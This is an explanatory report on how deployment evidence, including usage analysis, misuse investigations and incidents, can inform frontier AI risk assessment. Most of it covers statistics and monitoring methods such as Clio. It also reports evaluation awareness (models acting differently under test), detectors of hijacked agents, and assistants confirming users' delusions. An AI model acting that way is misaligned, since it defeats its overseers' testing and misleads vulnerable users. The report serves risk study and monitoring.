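# Evidence from deployed models in frontier AI risk assessment

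## How frontier AI risk is assessed, and where evidence from use comes in

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and a single model can draft a letter, explain a protein or work for hours on a computer program. That breadth also makes it useful to people who want to do harm, so developers assess the danger of each new frontier model before they release it. In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Developers can rarely measure either directly, so they mostly test what the model can do and infer from the results what might happen.

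In this report, "usage evidence" means the further evidence that builds up once a model is in use: records of what people ask it for, cases of misuse that the company has investigated, and incidents in which the model did damage or exceeded its permissions. It can confirm or undermine the reasoning that led to the model's release, but the standard procedure gives it only a small role.

### The standard procedure

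In September 2023, AI companies began to publish policies on how they assess and respond to severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. The policies differ a good deal, but most share the same few steps.

The first step is to set out a threat model, which describes who would cause harm, how the model would help them, what obstacles they would have to overcome and what the effect would be. The most common threat models in the policies concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says analysts may start with a catastrophe and ask how AI could contribute to it, or start with an ability of the model and ask who might abuse it. They also consult specialists, study comparable technologies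 and work through scenarios in tabletop exercises.

Next the developer runs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model has the abilities that the threat model requires. These tests vary widely in the effort they take. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a version that takes little effort, in which the developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe enough. If the new model is consistently weaker, the developer can stop there. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that would-be attackers are held back by lacking, such as laboratory technique, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. A threat simulation goes further by having novices work through a harmless stand-in for part of the attack, some with the model and some without. The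 difference between the two groups' results estimates uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with the model than with the other means available.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. One typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers (automated detectors that flag or block content of a given kind), account bans, identity checks and restricted access. Under many policies, the developer then also judges whether the danger that remains with the safeguards in place is acceptable. Depending on the outcome, it releases the model, releases it to a limited group,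 strengthens the safeguards and assesses again, or holds the model back.

Older safety-critical industries set limits on accidents, whereas a capability threshold applies to the model. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In their April 2026 review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and say they often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are and what they want.

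### The links of a misuse threat model

The proxy leaves a lot out, even in a simple case. A criminal group with moderate resources uses a model to collect the email addresses of small firms, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. It then locks the firms' files and demands a ransom. The model's release makes this crime worse only if several conditions all hold, and the developer knows much more about some of them than others.

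| Link | In the ransomware case | Main basis before release |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | How many such groups exist, and with what skill and money | Expert estimates |
| Intent | How many would choose this crime, and how long they would persist | Expert estimates |
| Access | Whether they can get the model to help despite its safeguards | Attempts by hired testers to defeat the safeguards |
| Uplift | How much time and skill the model saves over other tools | Capability evaluations, sometimes trials with people |
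| Remaining obstacles | Breaking into a defended network, collecting the money, avoiding arrest | Expert judgement, sometimes a partial simulation |
| Harm | Money lost, data exposed, services interrupted | Estimates from earlier attacks |

Capability evaluations mainly address the fourth row. Even there they are an imperfect measure, because most of them test what the model can do alone, whereas uplift is what a person gains from using it. They may also underestimate what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may allow a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

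Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn such a chain into arithmetic. Their actor is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Two curves do most of the work. One gives the probability of success, S(t), for a novice who spends time t on the attempt. The other, w(t), describes how novices differ in the time they are willing to spend. With N attempts a year and an average harm H from each success, a stripped-down version of the calculation is:

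expected harm per year = N × H × ∫ w(t) S(t) dt

The developer estimates this risk without the model, and then with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the added risk. A helpful model raises S(t) because the novice gets further with the same weeks of effort, but safeguards lower it by making the novice spend some of those weeks getting around them. Clymer and colleagues estimate that lost time by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards on the developer's behalf.

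The formula multiplies its inputs, so if the true number of attempts is ten times the estimate, the result is ten times too low, just as it would be if the chance of success were ten times the estimate. Further testing of the model would not reveal the error in the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues take some of their inputs from surveys of experts. That is a reasonable way to start when nobody has data, but the experts are guessing about people they have never met, and the final figure is only as good as those guesses.

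Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the same point about security benchmarks. They argue that a high score is only partial evidence of how often attackers will use a model. Attackers also care whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, demands little expertise and gets past existing defences. How much harm follows is a separate question, and depends on who adopts the tool. They illustrate these factors with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money. A model can write the message, but the operation also needs infrastructure such as web domains, and if that is the bottleneck, a better message helps the attacker little. They also cite an older argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most susceptible people reply, in which case a test of persuasive writing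 would measure the wrong skill.

### What each kind of usage evidence can inform

Much usage evidence comes from production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles. In aggregate analysis, a company sorts large numbers of these conversations by topic or type of request, usually by machine, and reports prevalence, which is the share of conversations, turns or users in which something occurs. The results bear on intent, since they show what people try to get, and on access, since they show how often the model complies or a safeguard intervenes. They reveal little about the other links, because a conversation seldom shows who is typing and ends before anyone acts on the answer. Some traffic is also missing from the analysis because some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs.

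Investigated cases are fewer but much more detailed. An analyst starts from a suspicious account, follows it across conversations, connects it where possible with evidence from outside the company, and tries to work out who was behind it and what they were attempting. Several companies publish such cases in threat-intelligence reports, which describe the actors, their methods and the company's response. A good case can provide evidence on the first three links together. It may also show where the attacker got stuck, which is direct evidence about remaining obstacles and hard to get any other way. A case is suggestive at best about uplift, because the investigator sees what the attacker did with the model but has to guess what the same attacker would have managed without it.

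An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its permissions. Incidents are the main source of evidence for the last link, harm. They matter even more for threat models with no human attacker, in which the model itself takes a damaging step that nobody asked for. Instead of asking about actor and intent, assessors then ask whether the model tends to behave this way, what its permissions allow, and whether anyone is watching. A small incident can reveal the whole sequence at once. But Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a database of incidents cannot be used to measure risk unless one also knows how widely the systems are used and what share of incidents people report.

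### Public deployment, internal deployment and testing

Where an event took place also matters. In public deployment, people outside the company use the model, through either a product open to everyone or an arrangement for selected customers. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use it. Staff keep using a model after its release, so this definition is more practical than that of Ziosi and colleagues, who limit the term to models that nobody outside the company can use. In testing, the developer or an outside evaluator sets the task and the surroundings to learn about the model.

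Misuse by strangers is mainly a problem of public deployment. Inside the company, the users are known, and the greater worry is what a model might do on its own while it works on the company's code and computers. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about public releases. A company that completes an assessment just before public release may therefore have already used the model for months. Some policies account for this by requiring safeguards during development once a model crosses their highest thresholds.

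If a test environment is connected to the outside world, the model being tested can reach real people's systems. Any such access is an incident like any other, and it is evidence about the tester's precautions as well as the model.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A risk assessment is a prediction, and people usually improve predictions by checking how they turned out. IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment techniques that Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) adopts in full, lists comparing actual outcomes with predicted ones, to improve later assessments, as a use of monitoring. It treats this comparison as optional, but it recommends that analysts identify the input parameters that are critical to the result and likely to change. Someone should then monitor those parameters so that the organisation can update the assessment and, if necessary, reconsider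 its decision.

Estimates of likelihood can be biased and often rely on expert opinion, and past data can become a poor guide when circumstances change. An assessor who never learns what happened will repeat the same mistake in the next assessment. In the ransomware case, the critical parameters likely to change include how many groups attempt attacks, how long they persist and how well safeguards work. A capability evaluation doesn't measure any of these.

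For the gravest threats, comparing a risk assessment with what happened gives little evidence of whether the assessment was right. If an attack with a biological weapon is unlikely in any given year, a year without one is consistent with both a sound assessment and a badly mistaken one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that harms of this kind may strike quickly, irreversibly and without adequate warning, so developers cannot release a model and wait to see what happens. They can check the intermediate steps toward such harm: whether novices are trying, how far they get and what stops them. The standard also suggests monitoring for precursors and early indicators.

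Most of what such checks require is still missing for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's account of capability assessments mentions observing deployed models only briefly, as something that may provide further insight. Ziosi and colleagues review the available data and find gaps throughout. A few developers publish summary usage statistics, but disclosure is limited overall, and researchers often have to infer where models are used from surveys and voluntary reports. The companies that build applications on top of the models log activity inconsistently and without common standards, and the logs raise unresolved privacy questions. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and are not compatible with one another.

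More data would not by itself close the gap. One open problem that Ziosi and colleagues list is how to link records of use with records of real-world impact, so that together they can inform a risk analysis and later help review it. A related problem is how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies in a single model of a risk. They class both as points where frontier AI departs from or strains established risk management, which is a stronger criticism than saying that companies have been slow to apply a known method. They aim to set an agenda and don't propose a solution to either problem.

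Company policies have a corresponding gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined whether developers have a formal process for adding risks they discover after deployment to their threat models. It found that Google DeepMind promises to update its risk domains and thresholds at least once a year, but does not describe how a new risk found through monitoring would trigger new threat modelling.

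## What can be inferred from records of use

The results of monitoring a model after release are easy to misread, because the misuse that matters most is very rare and the people responsible for it try not to be found. A developer may search a million conversations for a kind of misuse and find none, or it may find one alarming case and not know how many others it missed.

### Finding nothing in a sample

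Suppose a company draws a million conversations at random, checks every one without error, and finds no request for help with a particular crime. If such requests make up a fraction p of all conversations, the chance of finding none among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. This gives what statisticians call the rule of three: the company can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, or three in a million in this example.

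A bound of three in a million may still allow a lot of requests. If the service handles 100 million conversations a week, there could be as many as 300 each week.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is an OpenAI study that replays real conversations with an unreleased model. It gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and is therefore unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once in that sample is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 30 million conversations.

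Tests before release usually involve far fewer queries than a model receives in use, so they can miss rare behaviors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, instead of waiting for one to appear. The highest probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger, so the researchers can forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. But the forecast depends on the later queries resembling the tested ones, and a determined attacker's queries may not.

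The rule of three also assumes that the search would have found any case that existed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If a company's check catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

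It also matters whether n counts conversations or people. One person with a criminal plan may hold hundreds of conversations about it, while most users hold none. If the million conversations came from 20,000 people, the bound on the share of people with such plans is 3/20,000, or 15 in every 100,000 users, which is much weaker than the number of conversations suggests.

Williams and colleagues use a more cautious version of the bound. They looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic, for which the rule of three would give a limit of roughly 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit could miss any kind that occurred fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. These assumptions raise the limit to about 0.003%, nearly seven times as high. Even this figure assumes that the audit detects every kind that occurs ten times or more, which they did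 not verify for rare or subtle behaviour.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At this scale, a company needs classifiers to do most of the searching, and classifiers make mistakes. Consider a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows its results for 10 million conversations, depending on how common the harm is.

| Prevalence | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
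|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. As harmful conversations become rarer, the number of correct flags falls, but the number of false flags stays at about 10,000 because nearly all the traffic is harmless. In the last row, an analyst would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find one that is harmful.

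A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, this classifier would have a precision of 99.9%, so a developer that published only that number would give a very misleading picture of the flags its staff have to review. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, addresses this by also calculating precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is probably much higher than the actual prevalence of the most serious kinds of misuse.

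Real detectors can do considerably worse than the invented one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to recognise when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above other activity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when set to catch about 80% of attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of the activity were attacks. If only 0.1% were, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

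The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless activity. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", the harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A service used by many security professionals or biology students will have plenty of hard negatives, so its false-alarm rate may be well above the one its developer measured on everyday conversations.

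All this affects estimates of prevalence as well as the workload of reviewers. In the last row of the table, the classifier flags about 0.101% of traffic, roughly 100 times the true prevalence. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of cases caught − false-alarm rate)

But the correction is reliable only if those rates are known very precisely. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the analyst uses 0.09%, the formula gives 12 cases per 100,000 conversations instead of one. If the analyst uses 0.11%, it gives a negative number. When misuse is very rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can be larger than the rate of misuse itself.

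A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false flags. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both classifiers may well flag a novelist's realistic poisoning scene. That is a good reason for the second check to use different evidence, such as the account's history.

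### How much a quiet year should reassure

Sometimes assessors want to know whether a danger exists at all. For example, they might think there is a 10% chance that novices will use a certain model to attempt a serious crime. They expect attempts at random times, averaging one a year, if the danger is real, and none otherwise. A year then passes without a detected attempt.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

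new probability = p e^(−dλT) / (p e^(−dλT) + 1 − p)

Here p is the earlier probability, λ is the number of attempts per year if the danger is real, d is the share of attempts that the company detects, and T is the number of years. If the company detects every attempt, the probability falls from 10% to 3.9%. It doesn't fall further because even a real danger would produce a year without attempts 37% of the time. If the company detects only one attempt in five, it should expect a year with no detected attempts whether or not the danger is real, and the probability falls only to 8.3%.

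More quiet years would lower the probability further, but slowly. Reaching 1% would take about 2.4 quiet years if every attempt were detected, and 12 if one in five were. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Williams and colleagues, for instance, took their data from four ChatGPT models that OpenAI deployed within about eight months. If the danger would produce one attempt every 20 years, a quiet year with perfect detection would lower the probability from 10% to only 9.6%.

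*Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's people report that they have had none, burglary there is at least rare, provided they are telling the truth. If only 10% report, and they have had none either, we know far less about how common burglary is. A company that finds no misuse therefore needs to ask how much of the use its data covers, which it can't tell from the number of misuse cases alone.

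The share of attempts detected is the hardest number to obtain, since nobody can count the attempts a company missed. A company could hire testers to imitate attackers and measure what share of their attempts its monitoring catches, though real attackers may be more or less careful than the testers. The starting probability is often an expert's guess, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can give a false sense of precision.

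People who disagree about the starting probability can still use the formula. A quiet period multiplies the odds that the danger is real by e^(−dλT). Someone who began at 10% and someone who began at 50% should therefore change their odds by the same factor, as long as they agree on how often attempts would occur and what share of them the company would detect. If they disagree about detection, they can investigate the detection rate next.

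### Selection, censoring and displacement

These calculations assume that missing cases resemble the recorded ones, but they often differ. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes several of the resulting biases in drug safety studies.

Conversation records have selection bias, which arises when the people in the data differ from the people the study is about. The ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used excludes temporary chats and users who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to choose settings that keep a conversation out of such a sample.

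The number of misuse cases a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Hammad and colleagues explain that a drug can appear to cause more side effects simply because doctors examine the patients who take it more closely. Similarly, a company that doubles its team of investigators will probably find more misuse even if nothing has changed among its users. A difference between two companies' case counts may therefore reflect differences in their investigations more than differences in their models.

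Censoring occurs when observation stops before the outcome. In a drug trial, it is most harmful when patients drop out for reasons connected with the outcome, which Hammad and colleagues call informative censoring. An AI company's safeguards cause it by design. When a model refuses a request or the company bans an account, the company cannot see what that person would have done next, and it bans people because they seem dangerous.

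Suppose 200 people ask a model for help with a weapon and the safeguards stop 190 of them at the first message. Those 190 conversations contain almost no information about the users' skill or persistence. They give the company some evidence that its safeguards work, but hardly any about what those users could have done with an unprotected copy of the model. The short conversations therefore don't show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

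Some of the 190 may also go elsewhere, either to a competitor with weaker safeguards or to a model that anyone can download and run privately. This displacement can improve a company's figures while the total amount of misuse stays the same. If detected attempts fall from 40 a month to 10 after a company tightens its checks, the people behind the other 30 may have given up, moved to another service or learned to word their requests more carefully. The company cannot tell from its own records which of these happened. If they moved, the company has reduced the harm that its own model contributes to, but the potential victims may be no safer.

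Past traffic is least useful when a model gains a new ability, which is also when assessors need evidence most. People ask a model for things they think it can do. If nobody asked last year's model to break into a company's network from start to finish, the reason may be that it would have failed. A new model that can do it will attract requests unlike any in the old records. Williams and colleagues caution that their method's good results across several successive ChatGPT models are not evidence that it would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. In the formula above, the new ability changes λ, so the quiet years before it arrived provide very little evidence about the new value.

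### What one confirmed case can establish

Although it is hard to measure how often misuse occurs, a single case is the most valuable evidence there is for some purposes. If a risk assessment assumes that no criminal would trust a model to carry out an intrusion, one criminal who did so proves the assumption wrong. Neither the sample size nor how the case was found matters, as long as the investigators have the facts right, so a flag from a classifier with a precision of 0.9% would not be enough.

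Careful assessors rarely say that something is impossible, but a case can still change their estimates considerably. For example, an assessor might think there is a 90% chance that attempts of some kind occur once in 20 years on average, and a 10% chance that they occur once a year. If the company detects every attempt and finds at least one in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to 59%. A year with no attempts would lower it only to about 4%.

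The same case is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. Even if investigators had checked a random sample of n conversations perfectly and found exactly one case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n, with the top more than 200 times the bottom. Most cases don't come from a random sample. An investigator may find one through a tip from the police or a victim, and then there is no sample size from which to calculate a rate.

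The case also refutes only the assumption it bears on. A failed attempt disproves the claim that nobody would try, but not the claim that the model is too weak to help.

### How vaccine monitoring arrives at a rate

To turn cases into a rate, researchers need to know how many people were exposed and how many cases would have occurred anyway. A clear example is RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, which the United States licensed in August 1998. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The difference was not statistically significant.

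In July 1999, the CDC, the American public health agency, published *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Doctors and others had sent 15 reports of intussusception to a national system that accepts reports but does not search for cases. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June. From New York hospital records, the agency calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. Only 11 of the reported cases occurred within that week among infants vaccinated by June, so the reports alone showed no excess.

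But the agency knew that many cases go unreported, so it also used studies that searched for cases directly. At a large healthcare provider in California, researchers reviewed the hospital records of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. The rate of cases in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant followed for one year), compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. The numbers were too small to be conclusive, but data from Minnesota showed a similar pattern, and CDC recommended postponing further doses.

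Larger investigations then confirmed that the vaccine caused intussusception. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, there were one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. At that rate, the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases to detect.

Voluntary reports could not have produced that estimate. The American drug regulator, the FDA, says its database of reported side effects cannot be used to calculate how often they occur. The product may not have caused the reported event, many events never reach the database, some appear twice, and publicity affects how many people report.

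An AI company can count its own conversations exactly, which gives it one advantage over the vaccine investigators. But hospitals recorded bowel obstructions whether or not the infant had been vaccinated, so researchers could search for cases the reporting system had missed and compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. A company that sees a suspicious conversation usually has no equivalent record of whether a crime followed, or of how many similar crimes people committed without its model.

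## Aggregate analysis of user conversations

AI companies receive millions of messages a day, far more than their staff could read, and users often share medical, financial or family details that they expect to stay private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system, also called Clio and since renamed Anthropic Insights, that addresses both problems. Language models read the conversations, and most analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Similar tools already existed for other kinds of text, but Tamkin and colleagues describe their work as the first in-depth analysis of direct traffic on a major AI assistant. Most of the research below either uses Clio or responds to it.

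### From conversations to clusters

An analysis starts with a set of conversations, usually a random sample. A small, cheap model reads each one and records several attributes, or "facets". Some are simple, such as the language or the number of turns. Others summarize an aspect of the conversation, such as the user's request, in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to be specific about harmful content.

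Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters by placing k centre points, assigning each summary to the nearest one, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating. Every conversation therefore ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. For a large sample, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

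For each cluster, a larger model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The model also groups similar clusters under broader headings, and groups those again, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to a topic as narrow as help with writing a dark comedy.

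Besides the instruction to omit private details, two measures protect users. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then grades each description from 1 (identifies a person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the descriptions that fail. A grade of 3, where the details could narrow the search to a few thousand people, passes.

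Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that price, a company can afford to repeat the analysis often.

### How Anthropic tested it

People checked each stage by hand. The researchers also ran the whole system on artificial conversations with known topics to see whether it would recover those topics.

| What they tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
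| Accuracy of summaries | 200 conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Accuracy of cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% for random conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Conversations in the right cluster | 5,904 assignments | On average, 3% of a cluster did not clearly belong |
| Recovery of known ordinary topics | 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics | 94% accurate |
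| Recovery of known harmful topics | 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 topics | 84% accurate |

Clio's results are good, but they are weakest on harmful topics, which matter most for risk. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test itself, because Claude was reluctant to write realistic harmful conversations and some of the topics overlapped. Each harmful topic also had about 1,000 conversations on average, so the test shows how well Clio recovers common kinds of misuse but provides little evidence about a kind that appears in three conversations out of a million.

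The researchers used an automated grader to measure how much identifying information remained after each stage. They give the sample as 5,000 conversations in the text but 25,000 in a table. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions got a failing grade. The grader had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

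In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies. It found that a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. A precise percentage from this kind of analysis can therefore measure something slightly different from what the researcher intended.

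### Finding abuse and checking classifiers

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for violations of its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

Aggregate analysis has worked best against coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and only the similarity between them revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. In another case, accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third, people were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the accounts by hand before removing them, since Anthropic does not ban anyone based only on a cluster of similar conversations.

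Clio can also reveal uses that nobody thought to test for. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and its safety team ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. The team used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts, or what their users had been doing.

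Anthropic also used Clio to study conversations about the 2024 US elections. A model first selected conversations even loosely related to US politics, and Clio then clustered them. Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns and the impersonation of officials, but most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also prohibit. This is useful evidence about users' intent, but it covers only what staff found, and a careful disinformation campaign would be harder to spot than a request for a leaflet.

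Clio's check on Anthropic's safety classifiers is the most informative of these uses for a risk assessment. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong.

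The classifiers' false alarms included job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Tests before release were unlikely to find all these gaps, because someone would have had to think of each one first.

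A missed flag does not mean that the user got what they wanted, since the model may have refused. The comparison also assumes that the rating model is correct. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the rating model and the classifiers share.

### Measuring a harm that has no attacker

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study how often an assistant might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. Many threat models begin with someone who wants to do harm, but disempowerment can happen even when no one intends it.

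The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three forms. In a severe case of "reality distortion potential", for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. In the other two forms, the user hands over moral judgements ("I only trust your ethical guidance") or personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers also rated circumstances that might make these effects more likely, including emotional attachment to the AI and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

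The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A stronger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

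About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A product's overall rate can therefore fall just because more programmers use it, even if the rate in conversations about relationships stays the same.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users appeared to regret something they had done, such as sending a message the AI had drafted, of which one said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because the method detects only what users mention in the same conversation.

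The other figures are uncertain too. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would meet that standard. The clusters cover 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, while only about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample, were rated severe. If the model had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the "severe" cases would really be moderate. On the other hand, the first screening step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations, which would lower the count. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

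To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also make fewer plain mistakes, which would reduce complaints about mistakes and make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated interactions. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

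Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, though not when they showed regret about something they had done. A company that trains its models to please users in the moment may therefore encourage answers with this potential. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

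The study gives threat models a rough count of exposure in place of a guess, and shows that exposure is concentrated among people seeking personal advice. The potential for harm also rose with the user's vulnerability, so assessors have good reason to look at vulnerable users separately. The study provides much less information about how badly people were hurt.

### How much freedom people give to agents

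Risk assessments of AI agents depend on how closely people supervise the agents. A model might be able to work alone for hours, but if its user approves every step, it has few chances to do damage unnoticed. Capability evaluations do not measure how closely users supervise agents in practice, because the tester sets the level of supervision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with Claude through the public API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic found that among the longest-running 0.1% of cases, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Experienced users also let it act without step-by-step approval more often than new users did.

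Runs grew longer smoothly, without the jumps at new model releases that one would expect if better models alone explained the increase. Anthropic concludes that existing models could already work more independently than users let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

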